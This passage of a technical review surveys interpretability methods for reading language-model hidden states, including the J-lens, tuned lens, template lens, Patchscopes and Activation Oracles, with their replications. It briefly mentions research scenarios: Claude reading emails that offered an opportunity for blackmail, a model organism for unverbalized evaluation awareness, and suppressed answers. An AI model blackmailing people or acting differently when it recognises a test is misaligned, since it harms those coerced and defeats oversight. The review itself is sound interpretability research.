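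They also swapped one concept for another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the directions of the old and the new concept, and V⁺ its pseudoinverse. Then c = V⁺h gives the amount of each concept in the hidden state, and the swap exchanges the two amounts:

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

Swapping along the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) turns (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). A swap succeeds if the model's top answer becomes the one that follows from the new concept. In Claude models of three sizes, swaps along J-lens directions succeeded substantially more often than swaps along the other directions.

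The swaps are better evidence than the removals. Setting a value to zero can itself do damage. The J-lens also derives its directions from effects on the output, so large effects from removing them are partly to be expected. A swap succeeds only if the model gives one particular new answer, which general damage would rarely produce.

On agreement with the output, the order was reversed:

| Test | Tuned lens | Logit lens | J-lens |
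|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the output | Best at every depth | Second through most of the network | Worst through most of the network |
| Recovery of the concept | Worst | Second | Best on all six sets |
| Effect of removing the concept's direction (two-step questions) | About half the J-lens's | About half the J-lens's | Largest |

### An offset that ignores the text

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses and found that, in roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicts better only because of its offset. There, the logit lens and the tuned lens assigned each token directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the trained matrix changed little. When the team removed the offset, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readings fell almost to zero.

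The offset is the same for every text, so this advantage carries no information about the text the model is processing. The offset probably works by favouring common tokens, as may also have happened with Qwen2.5 and OLMo2. But every translator starts as the identity, so a training run that ended too early would also leave a matrix that changes little. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to train for longer and check whether the matrix starts to contribute.

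Between about 38% and 58% of the way through the network, the cosine similarity between the J-lens's directions and the logit lens's rose from near zero to about 0.7. Their readings still differed, and these layers contained most of the cases where the J-lens showed concepts that the logit lens did not. From 62% to 92%, the two lenses' readings converged, while the tuned lens's remained different from both. In the last few layers, all three lenses showed the model's next token.

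### Mars and red

For the prompt that leads to "red" by way of "Mars", Gurnee and colleagues show the top token under each lens from the early middle of the network to the end, giving layers as percentages of depth:

- The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red".
- The logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the same upper layers as the J-lens. Below 58%, it shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea".
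- The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% onwards. "Mars" appears in some layers, but only at lower ranks.

The tuned lens predicts the model's final answer at 38% depth, much earlier than the other two lenses. But a researcher using it to study how the model reached "red" would conclude that the model had the answer early, and would probably miss "Mars".

Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, and then outputs the most likely token of that kind. The J-lens reading of "color" fits this explanation. If the layer at 38% contains only the information that the answer is a colour, the tuned lens may show "red" because it is a likely colour. A matching prompt that leads to Neptune and "blue" could test this. If the tuned lens still showed "red" at 38%, the reading would reflect only which colours are likely in general. If it showed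 "blue", the layer would already contain information about the planet.

The other examples follow the same pattern. When the model reads the sequence of a fluorescent protein, the J-lens shows a coherent series of concepts, while the tuned lens predicts the next letter. The tuned lens predicts blank space when the model reads a face drawn in keyboard characters.

### Why a fitted map reports what comes later

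A fitted map estimates what the final state will be after the later layers, given that the hidden state contains "France", while a derivative through those layers measures how the final state would change if the hidden state contained slightly more of "France".

Let x be the amount of "France" in a middle layer, and suppose it is always 0 or 1. A later layer then writes the amount y of "Paris":

y = clip(10x − 4.5, 0, 1)

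The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. For x = 0, the expression inside it is −4.5, so y is 0. For x = 1, it is 5.5, so y is 1.

A regression on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) fits a line with a slope of 1, so it reads "Paris" in any state that contains "France". The derivative is 0 at both points. For example, lowering x from 1 to 0.99 only lowers the expression from 5.5 to 5.4, which the function still clips to 1. The J-lens therefore doesn't read "Paris" at this layer. If the residual stream also carries x unchanged to the end, the derivative of the final amount of "France" with respect to x is 1, so the J-lens reads "France".

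The regression would score "France" and "Paris" equally here. A tuned lens would favour "Paris", because its training penalises any probability on "France" when the model answers "Paris".

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic commissioned, gives a similar explanation. When the model's state represents basketball, a regression also captures the associated ideas that later layers usually add. The derivative measures the effect of an increase in "basketball" too small to trigger that further processing, so it mostly reflects what the state already contains.

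Yan and colleagues give a formula for the difference between the regression slope W* and the average Jacobian:

W* − average Jacobian = average of (f(h) − mean of f) r(h)ᵀ

Here f(h) is the later state that both methods try to predict from h, and the vector r(h) measures how the distribution of hidden states departs from a normal distribution at h. The two methods therefore give different answers only if these departures correlate with the later state, as they do in the "France" example. The formula requires a smooth distribution, but with a little noise added around 0 and 1, the regression slope stays close to 1 and the average derivative close to 0.

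The derivative's advantage depends on the later layer acting like a switch. If the layer wrote y = x instead, the derivative would also be 1, and the J-lens would show "Paris" as early as the regression does. Averages over real text probably include both kinds of computation, so the J-lens should be less prone than a fitted map to showing answers early, but it can still do so.

### What a derivative can miss

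In the same example, "France" completely determines whether the model outputs "Paris", but the derivative is zero. A researcher who used the J-lens to find what controls "Paris" would miss "France". The lens could also miss any other concept that affects the model's output only by turning a computation on or off.

The result also depends on how many borderline states the text contains. The function rises from 0 to 1 with a slope of 10 as x goes from 0.45 to 0.55. If a tenth of all states fell in that range, the average derivative would be 1, the same as the regression slope in the original example. So whether the J-lens showed "Paris" would depend on a few states unlike the one being read.

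*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) proposes sorting the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters and averaging the Jacobian within each cluster. This should help when a direction has opposite effects in different kinds of text, because those effects would cancel in a single average. It wouldn't help with the switch, because the slope is zero on both sides.

### Which direction should one edit?

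According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the logit lens and the tuned lens are mainly for decoding and are of little use for interventions, while the J-lens's directions are useful for both. Zahedi and colleagues found a more even division between the logit lens and the J-lens on the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B.

Each prompt gave five examples of a task and then a new case, such as "France", to which the answer is "Paris". One edit, a push, added the direction of a different answer, such as "Tokyo", to the hidden state at the last position. Another, a swap, replaced "France" with "Japan" in the hidden state at that word and left the model to work out "Tokyo". For comparison, a third edit copied the entire hidden state from a prompt that contained "Japan".

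The push columns below give the first layer from which the edit worked on at least 90% of items. The other columns give success rates, with the swap's rate taken at its best layer.

| Task | Push, logit lens | Push, J-lens | Swap, J-lens | Copying the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Layer 7 | Layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | Layer 6 | Layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
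| Antonym | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | Layer 8 | Layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

At the layers where swaps with the J-lens's directions worked best on the first two tasks, swaps with the logit lens's directions succeeded in only 2% and 16% of cases. Random edits of the same size succeeded in at most 1%, so the J-lens's swaps don't work merely by disturbing the model.

Zahedi and colleagues explain the division by what each direction does. Residual connections carry the logit lens's direction for "Tokyo" to the output almost unchanged, so the model produces "Tokyo". Later layers usually turn the J-lens's direction into the word, so that direction is useful only if some processing remains. At layer 8, the two directions for the same word had an average cosine similarity of just 0.06.

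The last two tasks show that both lenses can miss information that a layer contains. Copying the whole state changed the answer in at least 80% of cases, so the state contained the word's meaning, but swaps along either lens's directions succeeded in at most 7%. One reason may be that the J-lens works poorly on words with several senses, as described earlier.

Another of their experiments tests whether a word the lens recovers also affects the answer. In the earlier question about Dallas, the J-lens shows "Texas" both at the city's name and, from layer 23, at the final word of the prompt. Swapping the state at the city's name usually changed the answer, but swapping it at the final word produced the new state's capital for at most 8% of American cities. For Dallas, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". A similar swap of countries worked for at most 22% of cities elsewhere.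 Pass@k would count "Texas" as a success at either position, although the model seems to use it only at the city's name.

### Do the results hold up elsewhere?

The team that invented the J-lens also wrote the prompts on which it did best. They published the prompts and code, and others have since tested the method on open models, with mixed results.

For *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia computed a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and wrote new test questions to suit the model. They report the following:

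- On multilingual prompts and typing errors, both the readings and the swaps replicated.
- On associations, the scores were poor. The reviewer still counts this as a success, because the test accepted only one answer per prompt and related words ranked much higher than others.
- On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept had a weak effect, and swapping the answer itself always worked better.
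- Poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or because the model was less capable.

The reviewer considers the core claims replicated, but only two of the six sets gave a clear success. The two-step result may also have another explanation. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", swapping "France" for "China" moves the answer towards "Beijing" directly, without a second step of reasoning. The reviewer thinks this happened on Qwen but not on Claude, where swapping the intermediate concept in the middle layers worked better than swapping the answer. The Dallas experiment is evidence against this explanation on Gemma, because a swap that shifted the answer directly should also have worked at the final word, and it didn't.

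In the tests on Claude, versions of the J-lens that counted only effects at the same position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The reviewer concludes that most of the J-lens's measured gain comes from counting effects on later tokens.

If that is right, representation drift explains less of the gap between the two lenses than one might think. But pass@k may understate the benefit of correcting for drift, because it counts a concept found at any layer. The logit lens gets full credit even if it finds "Mars" only in the upper layers. According to the reviewer, Gurnee and colleagues reported that even the same-position version gave better readings than the logit lens in earlier layers.

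*JLence*, a hobby project, tested the J-lens on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. In the 42-layer Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first at layer 25, with "France" close behind, while the logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. The project presents this as a successful two-step reading, but the evidence is weak because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so the model doesn't need "France" to reach the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also criticize the tuned lens for reading the answer early, as the J-lens did here.

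The same project found a different ranking on the first test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens's top token at layer 19 matched the model's prediction 10.7% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. The J-lens also matched more often in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9b, but in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen the logit lens did as well or better. The J-lens's poor agreement with the output on Claude therefore does not generalize to all models.

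Its swaps were effective but not always specific. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency together. In the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9b, the same exchange also changed the answer for Germany's capital to "Beijing", which had a probability of 0.72. The "France" direction seems to have represented something closer to "European country" than "France". In Qwen2.5-7B, the answer about Germany didn't change to "Beijing".

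The failed replication on GPT-2 mainly tested agreement with the output. The J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at every layer of the smallest GPT-2. This doesn't contradict the results on intermediate concepts, which the replication didn't test. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is stronger evidence against it because it is supposed to capture what the model may output later. GPT-2 may be an unusually hard test for any correction, because the plain logit lens already works well on it.

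How much the J-lens adds seems to depend on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. When one model was asked to think of a sport without naming it, the J-lens gave the sport a probability of 0.54 at one middle-layer state, while the logit lens showed punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already showed the right word, and the J-lens only gave it a higher probability. These are single readings chosen as typical of each model, so they don't show how often the lenses differ.

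The J-lens and the logit lens differed little on Minerva-7B. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both to look for answers that the model held but suppressed. Between 61% and 94% of the way through the network, the J-lens found 25 and the logit lens 21. The rank of the target word differed in only 14 of 125 cases. On one question about the Mona Lisa, the gap was clearer at 16% depth, where the J-lens showed the names of competing painters and the logit lens showed nothing related. From 64% onwards, the two were almost indistinguishable.

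J-lens readings may also be hard to turn into a reliable measurement. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used readings from the start of a model's reply to predict whether the model would output a marker associated with recognising a test. Predictions were scored by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. With Anthropic's readout, the median over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. Using a longer word list with the same lens raised the median to 0.717, but scores ranged from 0.821 on ordinary chat prompts to 0.516 on the hardest benchmark.

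## What can no list of single tokens show about a layer?

Every lens discussed so far ends with the unembedding matrix, so it can only produce scores for tokens. Correcting the coordinates improves those scores, but a hidden state may also hold information they can't show, such as a signal that only attention uses, a value that a later layer will delete, the number of characters in a line of text, or a concept whose name takes several tokens.

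Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives the step from hidden states to token scores in *What do your logits know?*. They showed images to three models that accept images and text, and asked for a one-word answer on whether a certain object was present. They then trained probes to recover other properties of the image. From the best hidden layer, the probes recovered almost all of these properties with near-perfect accuracy, including the colour and number of objects that the question didn't mention. From the final logits for "yes" and "no", they recovered mainly properties that could change the answer, such as blur or noise.

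The tuned lens's logits for the same two tokens, collected across the layers, kept much of the information in the hidden states. But anyone reading them as words would see only "yes" and "no". The rest of that information is in the exact values of the logits, and a probe has to be trained to extract it.

The full set of logits can lose even less information. A vocabulary has more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so a reader can usually recover the normalised state from the logits. In the three-word model, the logits of "cat" and "dog" are the two coordinates. Much of the loss therefore comes from keeping only the top few words.

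### Directions that barely affect the logits

Some directions change the logits so little that no list of top tokens would reveal them. A singular value decomposition of W_U can find them. It gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value, which is the factor by which W_U stretches a vector along that direction. In the three-word model with the extra third coordinate, the singular values are 1.73 for (1, 1, 0), 1 for (1, −1, 0), and 0 for (0, 0, 1), which has no effect on the logits.

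*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) sorts the singular vectors of the embedding and unembedding matrices by singular value and divides them into bands. A spectral filter then acts on the part of a hidden state that lies in one band. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) applies this method to text embeddings and describes it as a way to measure how much each band contributes to the final output.

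The tail of the spectrum, where the singular values are smallest, matters for attention. Attention heads often put much of their weight on a few tokens, called attention sinks, whose content has little to do with the prediction. The first token in the text is a common example. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. Cancedda found that signals in the tail cause attention sinks, and that tokens that receive attention from many others have large components there.

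He also suppressed parts of the spectrum and measured the loss. The loss stayed low even when he removed sizeable parts, as long as the attention sinks still worked. How much he could remove depended on the layer. A model can therefore do without much of the signal in some bands, but it depends on signals in the tail that don't correspond to any word.

A Jacobian lens accounts for effects on later layers, so it could in principle respond to these signals. But a working sink helps many heads on all kinds of text, so there is little reason to expect its average effect to favour one token over another. Even a perfect correction might not produce a word that describes the sink.

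A direction's singular value is only a rough guide to what a lens can show. A direction with a singular value of 0.01 still changes the logits by 10 if the hidden state has a value of 1,000 along it, and outlier dimensions can reach such sizes. Conversely, a direction that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the probabilities, even if its singular value is large.

### Information that later layers erase

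Direct logit attribution (DLA) applies the idea of the logit lens to a single component, such as one attention head. It measures how much the component's output c adds directly to the logit of a token w:

DLA(c, w) = u_w · (Γ c / s)

As before, u_w is the token's direction and Γ holds the learned factors of the final normalisation. The normalisation divides the final state by s. The method does not account for how later layers respond to c.

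Suppose an early head in the three-word model adds (0, 2), a later head removes it by adding (0, −2), and everything else contributes (1, 0). The final state is (1, 0), and the model predicts "cat". Without normalisation, DLA gives the early head a contribution of +2 to "dog" and the later head −2, even though the early head's addition never reaches the output. If we remove the early head, the later one has nothing to erase and adds nothing, so the prediction doesn't change.

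Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of such erasure in GELU-4L, a four-layer model, and called it memory management. The residual stream has a limited number of coordinates, so erasing information that is no longer needed may make room for other information.

They recommend testing a component on varied prompts, especially prompts with different correct answers, because averaging over them can cancel spurious contributions. In the example, a head that always adds (0, 2) seems to help by 2 when the answer is "dog" and to harm by 2 when it is "cat", so its average contribution to the difference between the right and wrong answers is zero. They also recommend activation patching, which measures indirect effects as well as direct ones because it lets the later layers respond.

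Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and caution that their finding may not generalise. Csordás and colleagues found that updates in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B partly cancel what is already in the residual stream, which is consistent with erasure in a much larger model. But they compared whole layers, so their result doesn't show which components erase which information.

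A lens that takes account of later layers can hide something that the model temporarily stored and used before erasing it. Between the two heads in the example, the logit lens shows "dog", which is correct if one wants to know what the layer contains. The J-lens doesn't show "dog", because the derivative of the final state with respect to the "dog" coordinate is 1 − 1 = 0. If a layer between the heads used "dog" to write "bark", the J-lens would show "bark" for a state that contains only "dog".

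### What later layers read

A direction may also matter mainly as an input to a later computation. Researchers often look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rebuild hidden states from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly the feature responds to a hidden state, and a decoder vector, which the feature contributes to the reconstruction.

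The usual way to label a feature is to multiply its decoder vector v by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens with the highest scores. According to the summary accompanying *Query Lens*, this often returns meaningless fragments. Even when the tokens make sense, they describe only what the feature makes the model more likely to write, not what activates the feature.

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, use both vectors. They treat the encoder vector as a key and the decoder vector as a value, and they include the effects that arise when later parts of the model process the feature. According to a summary of *Query Lens* on Paper Notes, they compute these indirect effects as products of Jacobians. In simplified form, with a single later module whose derivative is J, the difference on the decoder side is:

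- Unembedding the feature: W_U v
- Including the indirect effect: W_U (v + J v)

For example, let v be (0, 0, 1) in the three-word model. The head ignores the third coordinate, so unembedding v gives every token a logit of zero. If a later feedforward network adds twice the third coordinate to the second, J v is (0, 2, 0), and the feature raises the logit of "dog" by 2. The feature's effect on the output depends on that network, which unembedding v directly leaves out.

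Lee and colleagues obtained coherent lists of tokens for features that the logit lens left uninterpretable. They also propose the Subspace Channel Hypothesis, which is that later modules read features through subspaces (sets of directions) specific to each layer. If this is right, two modules could receive the same feature and respond to different parts of it, so no single list of tokens would describe its role in both.

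A coherent list of tokens can still misdescribe a feature. *From Input to Output* (2026) argues that neither the inputs that activate a feature nor the outputs it promotes fully characterise it. Its automated system describes a feature's inputs, outputs and function separately, and accepts an interpretation only if each description passes its own test.

Some features may have no useful description as tokens, even counting indirect effects. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to the decoder vectors of SAE features in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured whether each vector strongly favoured a few tokens by computing the excess kurtosis of its token scores, which is zero for a normal distribution and higher when a few scores stand out.

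A feature for numerical limits had a value of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. The value was 0.3 for a feature that marks the variable of a loop counting down in code, and 0.5 for one that marks the first digit of a page range in a citation. The top tokens for these two were unrelated to their apparent function. After excluding features that merely cause a particular next token, at most about 15% of features at any layer passed the threshold. This percentage is approximate because an SAE's features don't necessarily match the model's own concepts.

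### How much of a hidden state is made of tokens?

There are more J-lens directions than coordinates in the hidden state, so a combination of enough of them can usually reproduce any state. In the three-word model, the token directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and any state is a sum of positive multiples of at most two of them. Writing a state as a sum of token directions therefore means little unless the sum is short. If we allow only one token, the best match for (3, 1) is three times the "cat" direction, which accounts for 9/10 of the squared length.

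Gurnee and colleagues approximate a given hidden state with a sum of at most about 25 J-lens directions, none with a negative weight. They chose this limit because, beyond about 25, adding another J-lens direction typically improved the match no more than adding a random direction did. After subtracting the variance that the same number of random directions explained, the sum explained at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states at any layer.

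To get a vector for a concept, they asked the model to "Tell me about" it, recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other concepts. The best sum of 16 J-lens directions, which they call the J-space component, accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of this vector's variance. They then tested whether this small part matters.

In the main test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. The researchers tried to replace its choice with another item and counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. Swaps succeeded in 88% of trials along the J-lens directions themselves, 59% along the J-space components and 5% along the remainders.

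The contrast is partly due to the experiment's design, because the researchers gave every change the same size. A component with 6.5% of the variance has only about a quarter of the vector's length, so equalising the sizes increases it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment therefore shows that the J-space component has a much greater effect than the remainder when both are the same size, but not that it has a greater effect at their original sizes.

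In a further control, the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, and the remainder's success rate fell from 5% to zero. This suggests that the remainder had worked only because later layers used it to write the concept in token-like form.

Testing whether a model can name an item still favours directions defined by their effects on output tokens. A second test required the model to use the concept to reach a different word. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers derived a vector for the intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping this component produced the new answer in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When the J-lens coordinates were held fixed, the rate for the remainder fell to 6%.

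The remainder may matter more in other tasks. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes a result on Llama and Qwen models in which swapping the reconstructed components preserved the rate at which the models accepted a supplied answer, while swapping the remaining components reduced it. The difference may arise because a model can accept an answer without coming up with a word itself.

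### Information that the model uses without naming it

Gurnee and colleagues describe several cases in which a model uses information that the J-lens doesn't show. One concerns text with lines of roughly equal length. To continue it, the model has to track the number of characters to break the next line in the right place. In one passage, Claude broke the line at about the right column, but the J-lens showed no numbers at any position in the prompt.

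When the researchers asked how long the line was, number tokens appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". They then swapped the J-lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The answer changed to "65", but the same swap did not change where the model broke the line when continuing the text. Results were similar across eleven passages. The model therefore seems to store the count in one form for formatting and to produce a token-like version only when it needs one to answer a question.

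Grammatical tense gave a similar result. The researchers built a probe for tense and removed its J-space component. A past-tense sentence raised the probe's value by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" remained far down the J-lens's ranking. Someone who looked only at the top tokens could wrongly conclude that the layer contained no information about tense.

The reverse also happened when the model read JavaScript code with an instruction to imagine that it was Python. The J-lens ranked "python" much higher, which correctly reflected the instruction, but the output of a probe for the code's actual language hardly changed.

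One possible reason for such differences is how many parts of the model use the information. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* argues that a shared direction for a concept is useful when many computations write or read it. If only one part of the model reads what another part produces, the two can use any direction, even one that doesn't resemble a token's.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for tokens the model was likely to output. Over a wide range of layers, this reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. The information needed for the latter two tasks must be largely available elsewhere in the hidden state.

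### Ambiguous words and missing relations

Even a correct token can leave its meaning open. If a lens shows "bug", the layer may represent an insect or a fault in a program. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) addresses this by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix. The autoencoder approximates each token's direction as a sum of features f_j that many tokens share:

u_w ≈ Σ_j a_wj f_j

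If z is the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding matrix, the difference between the scores of two tokens is then approximately

score(bug) − score(insect) ≈ Σ_j (a_bug,j − a_insect,j) (f_j · z)

For the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scored "bug" 20.37 points higher than "insect". The shared features accounted for 20.43 points, an error of −0.06, and the leading features concerned software defects. A small set of features also distinguished word senses in held-out sentences. The method can explain why a token scores highly, but it relies on the unembedding matrix, so it can't reveal information that doesn't affect the token scores.

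A list also doesn't show how the model connects the words in it, as Gurnee and colleagues point out with the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight". "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" might produce the same list, even if the hidden state records which animal did the chasing. The researchers suspect that models may organise concepts into roles and relations that their method can't detect.

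### Concepts longer than one token

The word "blackmail" takes more than one token, so it has no J-lens direction of its own. When Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens showed "black", which a reader might take for a colour. Numbers may cause the same difficulty. Many models split them into digits, but *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that an intermediate result such as twenty-two has its own direction.

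Extending the J-lens to longer words is difficult because the probability of the second token depends on the first. To calculate the derivative for the whole word, one would have to make the model produce the first part before measuring the rest. Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens instead, which derives a direction from contexts where the word is about to appear:

1. Choose a vocabulary. They used about 12,700 common words.
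2. For each word w, have Claude write short passages on varied topics that lead naturally to w but stop just before it and never use it.
3. Run the model on the passages and average the hidden states at the last position. This gives μ_w for each layer.
4. Subtract the average for the other words, and correct for how much the hidden states vary in each direction.

The resulting direction for w at a given layer is

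t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the hidden states, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse covariance gives less weight to differences in directions that vary a lot anyway. Suppose that two unrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and that μ_w − μ is (2, 1). The difference of 2 is only a fifth of a standard deviation, while the difference of 1 is a full one. Ignoring λ, the formula gives (0.02, 1), so the direction depends almost entirely on the second coordinate.

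One can read a hidden state without the unembedding matrix by comparing it with each word's direction and ranking the words. Stein's lemma links regression slopes to average derivatives. It also links t_w to the J-lens, but only approximately, because real hidden states aren't normally distributed.

On the blackmail emails, the template lens showed "blackmail" at the same layer and position where the J-lens showed "black". On a question that required the model to think of photosynthesis, the template lens ranked the full word near the top, while the closest J-lens token was "phot". When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template lens's directions for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the first tokens of the two names didn't work.

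A larger test used two-step questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long. It had 126 questions for readings and 112 pairs of concepts for swaps. A reading succeeded if the concept was among the top ten results. The J-lens did well on single-token concepts, but its success dropped sharply as concepts got longer, and averaging its scores over all of a concept's tokens didn't help. The template lens succeeded about equally often at every length. Swaps showed the same trend.

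On single tokens, neither method was clearly better. In this test, the template lens was slightly worse at readings and modestly better at swaps. On an earlier set of 50 questions, it was better at readings and worse at swaps.

A more serious problem is that the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer too early, probably because it also relies on correlations.

Gurnee and colleagues report other faults. At the final layer, the word the model was about to write was among the top ten only 67% of the time, even when they considered only words in the template vocabulary. A few words ranked highly on many texts where they had no apparent relevance, so the researchers removed them from the vocabulary.

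Each word requires a few hundred runs of the model, so the full vocabulary takes several million. Adding phrases would multiply the number of runs, and the researcher would have to list every phrase in advance. A decoder that generates its own descriptions does not need such a list.

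## Can a language model describe a hidden state in sentences instead?

It can, if a second run of a language model replaces the output head. In this run, the model receives the hidden state as part of its input and can write anything about it. The new problem is that it may write things the hidden state doesn't contain.

### Copying a hidden state into another prompt

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, let a model explain its own hidden states without any training. One of their examples uses Vicuna 13B and the name "Diana, Princess of Wales":

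1. Run the model on the name and store the hidden state at the last token after layer l.
2. Write a second prompt that lists three other names, each with a short description, and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the model on the second prompt up to layer l and replace the hidden state at "x" with the stored one.
4. Run the remaining layers and let the model write a description.

Given the state from layer 1 or 2, the model describes a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it describes a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. At layer 6 it names Diana and gives her dates and her husband. The last token's state seems to incorporate the earlier words of the name over the first six layers, where the logit lens shows almost nothing useful.

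The dates might not be in the hidden state, because the layers that run after it is copied could supply them from the model's weights. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn of this. Moving the state to a new prompt only keeps out the rest of the first prompt. Even the name "Diana" could be a guess, since she is the best-known Princess of Wales. Trying the name of another Princess of Wales would test that.

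The logit lens is a special case of this method. If the second prompt is the same as the first, and the stored state replaces the last layer's hidden state at the same position, only the output head is left to run, which gives the same result as the logit lens. Applying an affine map to the state before inserting it gives the tuned lens.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues predicted a model's next token from a hidden state by using a prompt made of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again. They inserted the hidden state at the end of the prompt and took the token the model produced next as the prediction. They tested four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, these predictions matched the model's own top token more often than those of the logit lens or the tuned lens, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, they did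 about as well as the logit lens and slightly worse than the tuned lens.

The "tuned lens" in this comparison is essentially the regression map of Yom Din and colleagues with an offset, so the results don't show how Patchscopes performs against translators trained on the model's output probabilities.

They also used prompts such as "The largest city in x" to extract facts about whatever the hidden state represents. On GPT-J, this did significantly better than a trained probe on six of twelve tasks and significantly worse on one. For the currency of a country, its accuracy was 51%, compared with 18% for the probe. However, the scoring was generous, because an answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the first 20 tokens for any layer at which they inserted the state, while the probe had a single guess. The model can also recall "yen" by itself when the state encodes only "Japan", so a correct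 answer doesn't show that the state contained the currency.

SelfIE, a closely related method that Haozhe Chen, Carl Vondrick and Chengzhi Mao introduced in 2024, also inserts hidden states into a prompt asking for an interpretation. When such methods fail, it is hard to tell why. Goswami and Bompilwar point out that the fault may lie in the original hidden state, the model that interprets it or the second prompt, and they suggest trying several interpreting models.

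### Training a model to answer questions

Ordinary training does not teach a language model to interpret a hidden state from the middle of another run. LatentQA (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) fine-tunes a model, called the decoder, to do this. The training data consists of conversations in which a hidden instruction gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The decoder receives hidden states from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to give the answer that follows from the instruction.

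Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general decoders of this kind. An Activation Oracle is a copy of the model under study with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add small trained corrections to them. Its prompt contains the layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state and a question. After the second layer, the hidden state v is added at its placeholder, rescaled to the length of the vector h already there:

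h_new = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the formula adds (0, 5) and gives (3, 9). A v of (0, 1) would give the same result. An Activation Oracle, like the output head, therefore receives the direction of a hidden state but not its length.

The training data has about a million examples of three kinds:

- Questions about hidden instructions, from the LatentQA dataset.
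- Yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive.
- Text prediction. From up to 20 consecutive hidden states, the decoder has to write up to 20 of the tokens before or after them.

Text prediction needs no labels, so any collection of text can supply examples. It also seems to help. With the total fixed at 400,000 examples, a model trained on 60% text prediction did better on most tests than one trained only on questions. Training took 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

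*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies faults in the LatentQA conversations and in the text-prediction task. It proposes using better conversations, hidden states from several layers and positions at once, text the model itself wrote, and a larger injected vector. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unlabelled task.

### Training on reconstruction

Training on questions with known answers covers only properties that researchers can already label. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which avoid this limit. An NLA consists of two copies of a model trained together. The verbaliser turns a hidden state into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor is trained to recover the hidden state from that text alone.

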